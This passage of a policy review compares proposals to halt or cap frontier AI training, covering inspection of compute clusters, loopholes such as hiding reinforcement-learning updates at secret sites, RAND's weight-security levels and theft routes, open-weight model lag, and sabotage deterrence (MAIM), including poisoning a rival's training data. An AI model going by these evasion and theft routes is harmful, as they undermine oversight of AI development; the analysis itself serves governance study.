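The fourth step would be the hardest for a company to accept. A Chinese inspector could block an American company's run, and vice versa, and Article IV sets no deadline for a decision. Inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices, but they can remember what they have read. Scher and colleagues accept that some sensitive information would leak under the agreement. This is probably tolerable for medium-sized runs using known methods, which should contain fewer valuable secrets than the largest runs do now.

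The volume of work may be a bigger problem. At Clark's prices, a run of 10²² FLOP costs around $10,000, which a university department could afford. Flying in inspectors from two countries for every such run seems excessive. The agency could presume approval for safe types of work, as the draft allows for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Otherwise, it would need a very large staff, or the lower limit would have to rise. MIRI chose 10²² partly because models of that size have so far seemed innocuous.

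### Checking what the chips are doing

A company could avoid the procedure by training in secret, so Article VII requires continuous checks at every declared cluster. The agency can use inspectors, cameras and power readings. It can also make operators declare the jobs they run, then rerun some of them to check whether the results match the declaration. If an operator says a cluster was used on Tuesday to answer customers' questions, the rerun should produce the same answers with about the same amount of computation.

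Resident inspectors have precedents in other American industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors on site.

Scher and colleagues mainly want to distinguish training from inference, because the draft lets people keep using existing models. One way is to slow the links between chips. In ordinary training, chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the weights. A model with 100 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 200 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. A written answer takes up a few kilobytes and arrives almost immediately. Chips with slow links between servers could therefore still serve customers but would be very bad at conventional training.

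Reinforcement learning weakens this check, because most of the work looks like inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that a cheat could use monitored chips for 95 percent of its compute, generating the model's attempts at tasks, and use the other 5 percent at a secret site to calculate the updates to the model. For a monitored cluster of 10,000 chips, the secret site would need only about 530. Scher and colleagues are unsure that intelligence agencies could find a site of that size.

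The cheat would also have to repeatedly load the improved weights back onto the monitored chips. Inspectors who checked that a cluster was running only known, unchanged models should catch this. So the slow links may matter less than a reliable record of which weights are on which chips.

The agency could also restrict chips by limiting their speed or the precision of their arithmetic. As a last resort, it could make the operator switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes controlling declared chips a solvable problem. If the chips are gathered in a few large sites, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. Of the eight proposals and studies they compared, only the MIRI draft would gather the chips this way.

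They are right about the engineering, but their paper deliberately leaves politics aside. The switch is in the territory of the country that owns the data centre, and a government that wants to finish a forbidden run will not stop it because an inspector asks. Against a government, the checks therefore mostly provide a warning, and their value depends on how other governments respond.

### How well FLOP tracks danger

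In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler (2024) replied in *Training Compute Thresholds* that she had identified some real challenges but had misdescribed the existing regulations and paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds.

Evidence that a FLOP threshold works well enough for choosing which models to examine does not show that it works well enough for banning them. The European Union uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that need extra testing and oversight. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer loses some time and money. If a dangerous model falls below it, regulators can still act later, at least when the danger is an ordinary one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also describes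 compute as most useful as an initial measure, to be followed by a closer look. The halt proposals would prohibit training above a threshold of this kind, which would prevent harmless models above it from being built and could leave dangerous ones below it legal.

Critics of FLOP limits have a good case, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ widely in what they can do, depending on their data and design. Some of the critics' evidence is weak, though. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) credits a training method called Pixelfly with cutting training FLOP by 200 percent without loss of performance. No method can cut FLOP by more than 100 percent, so the figure is presumably a mislabelled speed-up. The test also involved image recognition, which tells us little about general-purpose models.

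The best argument for a limit in FLOP is that the alternatives have worse gaps. Testers can look for known dangers, such as help with making a virus, but Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that they can't test for a danger nobody has thought of. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, expect more capable models to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones. A compute limit has two decisive advantages for a halt. It covers those abilities too, and it applies before the model exists, whereas a regulator who waits for test results has to let someone build the model first.

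The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggests regulating the developer instead of each model, once a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute passes some level. This would catch a company that spread its effort over many runs, each below the cap. It would also cover risks not tied to any one model, such as careless handling of secret methods. Spending would be a sensible second trigger for the licences in *A Narrow Path* or the registration in Aguirre's scheme. A spending trigger would do little about a small group working with a stolen or downloaded model.

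### Where a training cap leaks

Post-training is the most serious loophole in the MIRI draft. DeepSeek made R1, which works through problems at length before answering, by training its V3 model further. Estimates of the two models' total training compute both fall between 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though they are too rough to show exactly how much the further training used. A model that took a lot of compute to train can therefore become noticeably better at hard problems with a fraction of that compute.

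The 16-chip line protects the post-training limit far less well than it protects the main cap. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but only 73 days to reach the post-training limit of 10²³. Someone with a legal, unmonitored set of chips and a downloaded model could therefore break the post-training limit in under three months. Memory would be tight for the biggest open models, and a small group may lack the data or skill to achieve much. Even so, Scher and colleagues are too optimistic when they call it feasible to prevent large modifications of open models. To make the post-training limit take two years to reach, they would have to lower the line to one or two chips, which inspectors could hardly enforce.

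Reasoning for longer at inference also gets more from a fixed model. By Aguirre's upper estimate, o3 used as much compute on a single puzzle as MIRI would let anyone use to train an entire model without approval. Scher and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that running the models available in August 2025 could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, and that this made monitoring easier. If later models can do a substantial part of AI research, the draft's reasoning implies that governments must also control inference, which requires more invasive checks.

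Only Aguirre proposes a specific limit on inference, 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, o3 would still need less than two minutes for a puzzle. But the limit would slow something like the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, in which 10,000 copies of an AI work at 100 times human speed. Aguirre roughly estimates that a GPT-4-class model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to work at human speed. If each copy needed that much, the group would need 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP/s to work at 100 times human speed. The limit would hold the group to between a tenth and a hundredth of that speed, provided that regulators treated the copies as one system.

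Aguirre's definition suggests that copies of a model that read each other's work should be counted together, because it includes all the computation that could have affected an answer. It excludes the work of unrelated customers in the same data centre. Checking which copies read each other's work would be difficult. For practical use, Aguirre suggests taking the speed of the cluster that runs the model, but a developer could then split the copies between two clusters. The limit also restricts only the rate of computation, so a system that ran at 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, three times as many as his training cap allows.

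Exceptions for narrow AI create the opposite problem, because they allow runs above the cap. The MIRI agency could permit a run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP for something like self-driving cars, subject to a veto by the United States or China. This is reasonable, because a system that only drives is not a step toward superintelligence. But the agency would have to inspect the training data, since a company could train a general model on large amounts of text and describe it as a driving system. Keep the Future Human puts more of the burden on the developer. A developer that trains and operates an advanced system that is general, capable and autonomous would be strictly liable, meaning that it pays for any harm even if it was not careless. To avoid this, it would have to show an approved auditor that the system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or use no more than a tenth of the compute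 allowed by the caps.

Neither approach deals with narrow models that are dangerous in their own field, such as biological models too small to reach even the 10²² line, and MIRI's agency may grant exceptions in fields that include "medical technology". The American executive order of 2023 set a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the caps in the table makes a similar distinction. That is defensible for proposals aimed only at superintelligence, but a government that also worries about engineered viruses would need a separate rule for biological models, based on what they are trained to do as well as how much compute they use.

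## Protecting model weights and research secrets

A limit on training doesn't stop someone from stealing a finished model and using it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already had the weights would need only the model's architecture (its basic design), which the weights may reveal, and enough chips for inference. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored might be enough to run a GPT-4-class model.

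Stolen research methods reduce the compute needed for training. Aschenbrenner guesses that American export controls raise China's computing costs about threefold. Chinese spies would cancel that effect if they stole a method that needed a third as much compute for the same result.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, compares what a thief gains from stolen weights and from stolen methods. Stolen weights are useful immediately. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Chip controls therefore limit the damage from stolen methods much more than from stolen weights. A terrorist group could do little with a training recipe that needs 10,000 chips, whereas China could use it for years. The main exception is post-training, because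 a small team can apply a new post-training method to a public model.

Methods are also easier to steal than weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and copying one terabyte takes more than two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second link, or about three months if the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second. But some of the most valuable methods fit into a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop in 2025 said an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

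### The case for locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner wants to protect both weights and "algorithmic secrets", but considers the secrets more urgent. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he accepts that stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much in 2024. But American companies were already working on the methods he expected to lead to AGI, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because they were running out of internet text to train on. A spy who obtained these methods in 2025 could use them in every later training run.

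He estimates that having the secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. He assumes that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, which is a gain of about 10 times over two years and 100 times over four. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite almost the same rate. They report that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

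The rate is well supported, but the value of a theft also depends on how far behind the thief is. Stealing American methods would be worth a factor of about 10 if China's were two years behind, but only about 1.5 if they were four months behind. Aschenbrenner's estimate therefore depends on his forecast that American companies will get years ahead if they can keep their secrets.

He imagines the Chinese government making AGI the top priority of its intelligence services and committing billions of dollars, thousands of staff and possibly special forces to stealing it. For example, he says states have already broken into iPhones with only a phone number and stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the American government. RAND cites testimony by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

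Some thefts require much less. According to a US indictment, a Google employee copied AI code into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner says the employee was caught only because he did other foolish things, such as immediately starting prominent companies in China.

To keep out a determined state, Aschenbrenner asks for measures such as these:

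- Data centres have no connection to outside networks and have as much physical protection as the most secure military bases. This applies to inference as well as training.
- Researchers work in rooms built for handling top-secret material.
- Staff need security clearances, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave.
- Several people must approve any code before it runs.
- Experts check the whole hardware supply chain, and chips encrypt the data they process.
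- The National Security Agency (NSA), or a similar body, regularly tries to break in.

A company that literally followed the rule for inference data centres could no longer sell online access to its best models, because a data centre with no outside connection cannot serve customers over the internet.

Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that the companies had 12 to 24 months to stop leaking the key methods. He thought AGI might be three or four years away and that secure data centres would take years to develop, so work on them also had to start immediately. He suggested that companies begin by copying quantitative trading firms, which protect secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour. Later they would need the government's help. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, and that only something like a government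 project could reduce the chance to below 10%. This is one person's guess, so it is weak evidence.

His historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940, Leo Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong, and Germany pursued heavy water instead. Secrecy worked because the Germans had made a mistake and had no other result to check it against. It would probably work less well for AI methods, since a company that tries a bad method can see from its own tests that the model has not improved.

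### What RAND's five levels withstand

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login; records of who opens sensitive files |
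| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; a programme to detect disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; occasional integrity tests for staff |
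| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with physical access |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant for the handful of operations that state cares about most. RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would stop most of these.

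The levels summarise expert opinion, and nobody has tested them by having spy agencies attack systems at each level. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, blackmail and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Strong protection against one method doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company that encrypts its weights perfectly can still lose them if an engineer leaves a second copy on a less secure server.

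In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national-security agencies to reach SL5. Aschenbrenner's plan requires roughly this level of security within a few years.

### Stopping terrorists and insiders only

Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who want to release a model for ideological reasons. This corresponds roughly to SL3. They reject the goal of security against the most capable states, which they call "implausible", and think that trying to achieve it would do more harm than good.

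The most persuasive reason Hendrycks and colleagues give concerns staff. They say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. If the companies dismissed these people, many would take their skills abroad. The remaining staff would have to move to isolated sites, and the companies would need years of extreme effort to close every route for espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to weaken American AI development and make a confrontation with China more likely, without stopping the theft.

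They also consider theft by China less dangerous than publication. China has reasons not to release an engineered virus, but some people who download a public model may want to release one. A company can withdraw an online service or block a user, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

Most of the proposed measures are ordinary. Employees would use multi-factor logins, close the blinds during presentations and have access to weights only if they needed it. Governments would relax the laws that limit background checks and tell companies how foreign hackers operate. Companies could also announce, truthfully or not, that their weights contained hidden backdoors, so that thieves would be afraid to use stolen weights.

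This separates terrorists from states more neatly than real cases do. In one of their own examples, officials in an adversarial country pressure a visiting researcher to reveal secrets before they let the researcher leave. Here a state attacks through an insider, so measures against insiders would help, but the officials could also threaten the researcher's family, which a company cannot prevent.

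### How much security is worth the cost

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that American companies as a group lose less from strict security than from theft. If security slows research by 10 percent, a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its competitors, but if every American company adopts it, the country keeps 90 percent of its speed and its lead. This is a good argument for legally requiring it of all companies. However, the 10 percent is only an illustration, and he does not explain how companies would replace researchers who could not get a clearance.

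Hendrycks and colleagues face another problem, even if terrorists are the only concern. Once China has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, terrorists can try to steal them from China. The weights would not be safe with a spy service either, since RAND's examples of severely breached organisations include several American intelligence agencies. Keeping the weights from terrorists therefore depends on the security of every state that has a copy.

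The best argument against the lockdown is that America might accept all its drawbacks and still have the weights stolen. RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible supports this. A sealed project would also look threatening to Beijing, because Chinese spies could no longer tell whether it was building a system for military dominance. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner fears more likely. But a government could greatly improve security without describing AI that way or announcing a race.

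*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, which appeared the year after RAND's report on weights, agrees that security that could keep out a state was far off and would greatly slow research, including safety research. It also argues that security below that level still matters, and this seems right. To steal from a company at SL4, China would have to use one of its few top-priority operations. There is a strong case for SL3 for everyone, and for SL4 for any model that could help design a pathogen or automate AI research. SL5 is harder to justify until someone shows that a company can reach it while keeping most of its researchers.

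If a halt ended the race to build better models, slower research would matter much less, so governments could lock up the existing weights more tightly. Protecting methods would still be hard, because thousands of researchers know them and would take that knowledge to other jobs. The MIRI draft would also have Chinese inspectors review American code, which Aschenbrenner's measures are meant to prevent, and American inspectors review Chinese code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector that reads the code on site and reports only whether the code complies. They call this idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspector.

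### Where security stands

According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2024 that its security was at level 0 on its own scale from 0 to 4, which corresponds to RAND's SL1. He thought DeepMind probably had the best security of any leading AI developer. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. These were a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

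Security had probably improved by 2026, but the most demanding levels were still out of reach. That July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published five security levels for research methods, matching those for weights. They wrote that most leading developers might already be following the lowest two and could probably begin on the third. The top two would require measures such as shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel, and perhaps government help. For weights, the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, is trying to make the highest level available to American companies. In *Security*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, its co-lead set a target of three years.

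A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the answers (distillation). RAND lists this among its 38 methods of attack, and its SL3 measures limit how many queries a user can make with the same credentials. Such limits are a weak defence if the competitor can open thousands of accounts, and a company that sells answers has to show them to its customers. RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain how well such attacks work.

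DeepSeek shows how hard it is to tell copying from invention. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests despite using about a tenth of the compute. They attribute this partly to better algorithms, including distillation from reasoning models, but distillation alone does not establish that DeepSeek copied an American model. The reported cost of $5.6 million was also less remarkable than it seemed, because it covered only V3's final training run. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

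Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in June 2026. He had expected American companies to get far ahead of publicly available models unless their secrets leaked, but the companies did not get far ahead. Leaks could explain this, but so could ordinary research. One of the methods he wanted to protect was reinforcement learning, which became central to reasoning models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as an example of something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Better security would not have kept that idea secret, because OpenAI's release of o1 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 within months.

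### When developers publish the weights

Many companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. Epoch AI compared the best of these with the best closed models, using an index that combines results from many tests. It found that the open-weight models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026. Its earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

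The real lag is probably longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that it is almost twice as long on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for as easily, as on public ones. The AI newsletter Interconnects objects that Epoch's index uses simple test set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. For hacking and other cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate for most abilities.

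Even eight months is short for a regime that denies chips but allows publication. If export officials kept every data-centre chip away from a terrorist group, the group could still wait until an open-weight model matched the closed model it wanted, then rent a server to run it. It might not need the server for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models of a year earlier or less. Chip controls would then delay the group by a year at most. They would still limit how many copies it could run, which matters for automating AI research but much less for getting instructions to make a virus.

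The higher training caps would not stop these models either. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored about the same on Epoch's index as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used an estimated 86 times as much compute, though Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 is below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which Aguirre would require registration and *A Narrow Path* would require a licence. Under Aguirre's counting rules, it might exceed that threshold if Moonshot had trained it on a larger model's outputs. The MIRI draft would have forbidden its training, which used almost six times the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

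Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to allow the release of weights for models above certain levels of capability, such as a model that matches an expert virologist. Developers could still offer such a model online to virologists whose identity and work they had checked. The precedent they cite for the agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons that no state can fully control.

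This is a good rule for biology, and it fits the paper's concern with terrorists better than chip controls do. Few people need a model with unrestricted virology skills on their own computer. But China would have to agree, because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai make some of the best open-weight models. It would have reason to, since a virus could spread there as easily as anywhere else. Governments would also have to test models before publication, because punishing a developer afterwards would not remove the copies. And developers would need at least SL3 security, or an employee who believed in open access could publish the weights anyway.

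The lag also determines how much warning governments would get. If a closed model reached the level of an expert virologist in January, an open-weight model might match it between May and September. States are unlikely to negotiate an agreement and set up a testing system in that time, so they would need to do both before any model reached that level.

It may already be too late to prevent some cyberattacks by securing model weights. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A browser maker can respond by sending out fixes faster, but the operators of old water and power systems, which Hendrycks and colleagues also want to protect, often cannot. A red line on virology models would not help these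 operators.

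## Bringing states in and acting against those that refuse or cheat

A ban on publishing dangerous weights, a chip register or a training cap would do little if China stayed out. Because nobody can order a government to join, the proposals have to offer governments a reason to take part and set out a response to those that refuse, or that sign and then cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on the threat of sabotage. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that can put pressure on other countries, with sabotage as a last resort. The other halt proposals depend mostly on international agencies, export controls and locks inside the chips.

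### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance by building superintelligence, they expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is complete, because its owner may be able to dominate them if it works, and everyone is in danger if the builders lose control of it. A state that expects its rivals to do this has much less reason to start.

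The rivals would begin with mild measures and escalate if those failed:

1. Spies find out what the state is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre, perhaps through its cooling system or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
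5. The rivals threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this deterrence needs no treaty, because states already have the motive and the means. A government can spy on a data centre and prepare a cyberattack without anyone's consent, so states only have to recognise the position they are in. Hiding a project in a fortified site would not help much, because the site would take a long time to build. Saboteurs would have time to act, and rivals could threaten other assets long before the site opened. A single determined rival might be enough to deter a project, since an American project that China had learned to tolerate could still provoke Russia.

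They would still like states to make the arrangement safer by discussing their limits, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics and say that only minimal forms of MAIM can work without new treaties. The more stable forms include verification and enforcement, which brings their position closer to that of treaty supporters than the original paper suggests.

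Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to keep its chips from terrorists for a different reason, which is that a terrorist group with a powerful AI system would threaten Beijing as well as Washington. This argument is convincing for engineered viruses, which cross borders easily. But it gives China a reason only to stop chips from leaving the country, not to tell Americans about the chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in. Self-interest would therefore support only half of the tracking system the paper proposes.

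### Seeing a rival's project in time

A government can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that AI projects are hard to monitor. Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is harder to see. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it. Chinese spies have to watch at least a dozen American companies that develop leading models, while American spies have to get into Chinese companies that work closely with their government. The spying that would reassure a government also helps it steal methods, which gives the other side a reason to hide more or to spread false information.

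Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it is trying to build superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new model design and find out too late that China had won. A frightened government would probably consider the second mistake worse and attack on weak evidence. Its rival could foresee this and decide to attack first.

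Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are right that poor information would frighten governments in either case. But their reply doesn't fully answer Arnold, because a doctrine that recommends sabotage also gives a frightened government a course of action. Their better answer is that states should let each other inspect data centres.

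Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government to secure those inspections by threatening to sabotage its rival's data centres. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the government has to say what would trigger the sabotage, but can't see whether the rival has done it until it has access to the data centres. The government could threaten unrelated targets instead, but MIRI thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist it as blackmail.

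Hendrycks suggests using the start of an intelligence recursion, when AI systems take over AI research, as the trigger. The idea is clear, but it would work poorly in practice because companies can hand over a little more of their research each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. A model trained to write ordinary software will also get better at AI research. MIRI worries most about how late the trigger comes, because there may be very little time left to stop a rival that has already deployed automated researchers.

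Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections leave months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no one has tested the threshold. The example supports the general point, but a power grid failure would be obvious, while another country would find it much harder to notice that a company's AI systems had started doing most of its research.

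MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at something outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. This would give governments far more warning, but MIRI accepts that it would also restrict a lot of harmless computing. A state that threatened to attack every large data centre would also be threatening most of the AI industry.

### What an attack would achieve

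Sabotage may only cause delay. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an attack they can resume from the last undamaged copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached about 11 percent of its potential targets, according to MIRI. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed but continued. A handful of games is weak evidence about a real conflict. Even so, a few months' delay seems a small penalty for a government that expects either to dominate the world or to lose its independence.

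RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the threat is credible. As Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Meanwhile, each government would study the other's work with near-paranoid intensity, in what the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

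Mazarr's "hundreds" may overstate how many sites an attacker would need to hit. Epoch AI's public map placed 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at 86 sites, and a recursion would presumably run at the largest. But missile strikes on even ten American data centres would start a war between nuclear powers, so having fewer targets doesn't make the threat much more credible. Cyberattacks are a more credible threat, but they are also the easiest for developers to recover from.

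Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree but think the difference matters less. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, so the victim has to know who attacked. Under MAIM, states act beforehand, and repeated failed training runs set a company back even if it never learns who caused them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time on defences, and if it ignored repeated warnings, other states would know its intentions. This is a sensible argument for having the option of sabotage, but it is a much weaker claim than that malfunction is "assured".

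MAIM depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that it can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it, and suggests that states could deliberately make their projects more visible and easier to sabotage. If developers instead became very good at stopping spies and hackers, missiles would be the only way left to stop a rival's project, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation". This makes MAIM hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's lockdown, because as American labs became more secure, China would lose the milder kinds of sabotage and have to choose between going to war and letting the labs continue.

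Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who favour MAIM should oppose RAND's highest security level, SL5, so that China can watch American projects and use cyberattacks if they alarm it, while people who want America to win should harden data centres and promise severe retaliation. Opposing SL5 would also make it easier for China to steal the weights.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also tried to put a number on MAIM. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down:

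0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

His figures imply a 42 percent chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, not the roughly 25 percent he concludes, because he defines the second step to include a six-month delay whether or not the United States backs down. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. These are one informed person's guesses, and both numbers are low for something that Hendrycks and colleagues call the default.

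Mazarr would replace the threats with restraint and resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but each would keep watching the other's closely and try not to fall behind. They would also prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, in some fields long before others, and so expects no country to gain sudden power over the rest. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

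Mazarr's plan is much safer than MAIM if he is right about the pace, but it could make matters worse if he is wrong, because he also wants to conceal, disperse and harden AI infrastructure against attack. This would protect it from a hasty strike but also hide it from the inspectors that every halt needs. His resilience programme includes work on AI alignment and control, but would not stop a developer from building a superintelligence before that work had succeeded.

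### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence too early, so they need every country to take part. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months, and that a joint pause with China would gain a couple of years if other countries continued. Their coalition therefore starts with the United States and China, the two countries that could do most to break a halt, and then brings in the rest.

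Members would get access to chips and AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and perhaps security guarantees. Outsiders would get no chips or chipmaking equipment, and could face sanctions and visa bans. These incentives should work well on most countries, which want data centres but have no chip industry. They would have less effect on a government like North Korea's, which is used to sanctions, but it would struggle to build a large cluster if every chip factory were under inspection.

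The coalition has nothing similar to offer its founders, the United States and China. The United States would give up its lead, let Chinese inspectors into its data centres and share control of the agreement with its main rival. China would have to accept American inspectors and leave its chip industry dependent on American consent. Neither can force the other to accept these terms, so the design works only if both fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

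Scher and colleagues keep the Executive Council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but they let it add states with power over AI development. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate because ASML is based there. Taiwan is a harder case because Beijing does not recognise its government, so it could not simply sign as another state. But TSMC's factories are the most important ones to inspect, and any inspection scheme would need terms that both Beijing and Taipei could accept.

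Articles X to XII of the draft cover suspected cheating. Members can call for challenge inspections of places where they suspect forbidden work. If normal pressure fails, the coalition can take "Protective Actions" to disrupt the project itself. To the targeted country, this might look a lot like MAIM. The main difference is that the agreement would already have defined what was forbidden. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would be a violation whatever its use, so nobody would have to judge how close its owner was to superintelligence.

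That is an advantage over MAIM, but a much smaller one when the suspect is the United States or China. A council that includes both is unlikely to agree on action against either. If the United States cheated, the outcome would depend on what China was prepared to do alone, and the two would be back to deterring each other.

The draft's Appendix C sets out a staged path from the present to the full agreement. A gradual start makes political sense because officials could learn to inspect each other's sites before their security depended on the results. But Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes a halt harder to verify, because chips may spread, the supply chain may become less concentrated, and AI may begin to speed up its own development. A staged path helps only if governments move through the stages faster than these changes happen.

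### Agencies, licences and export controls

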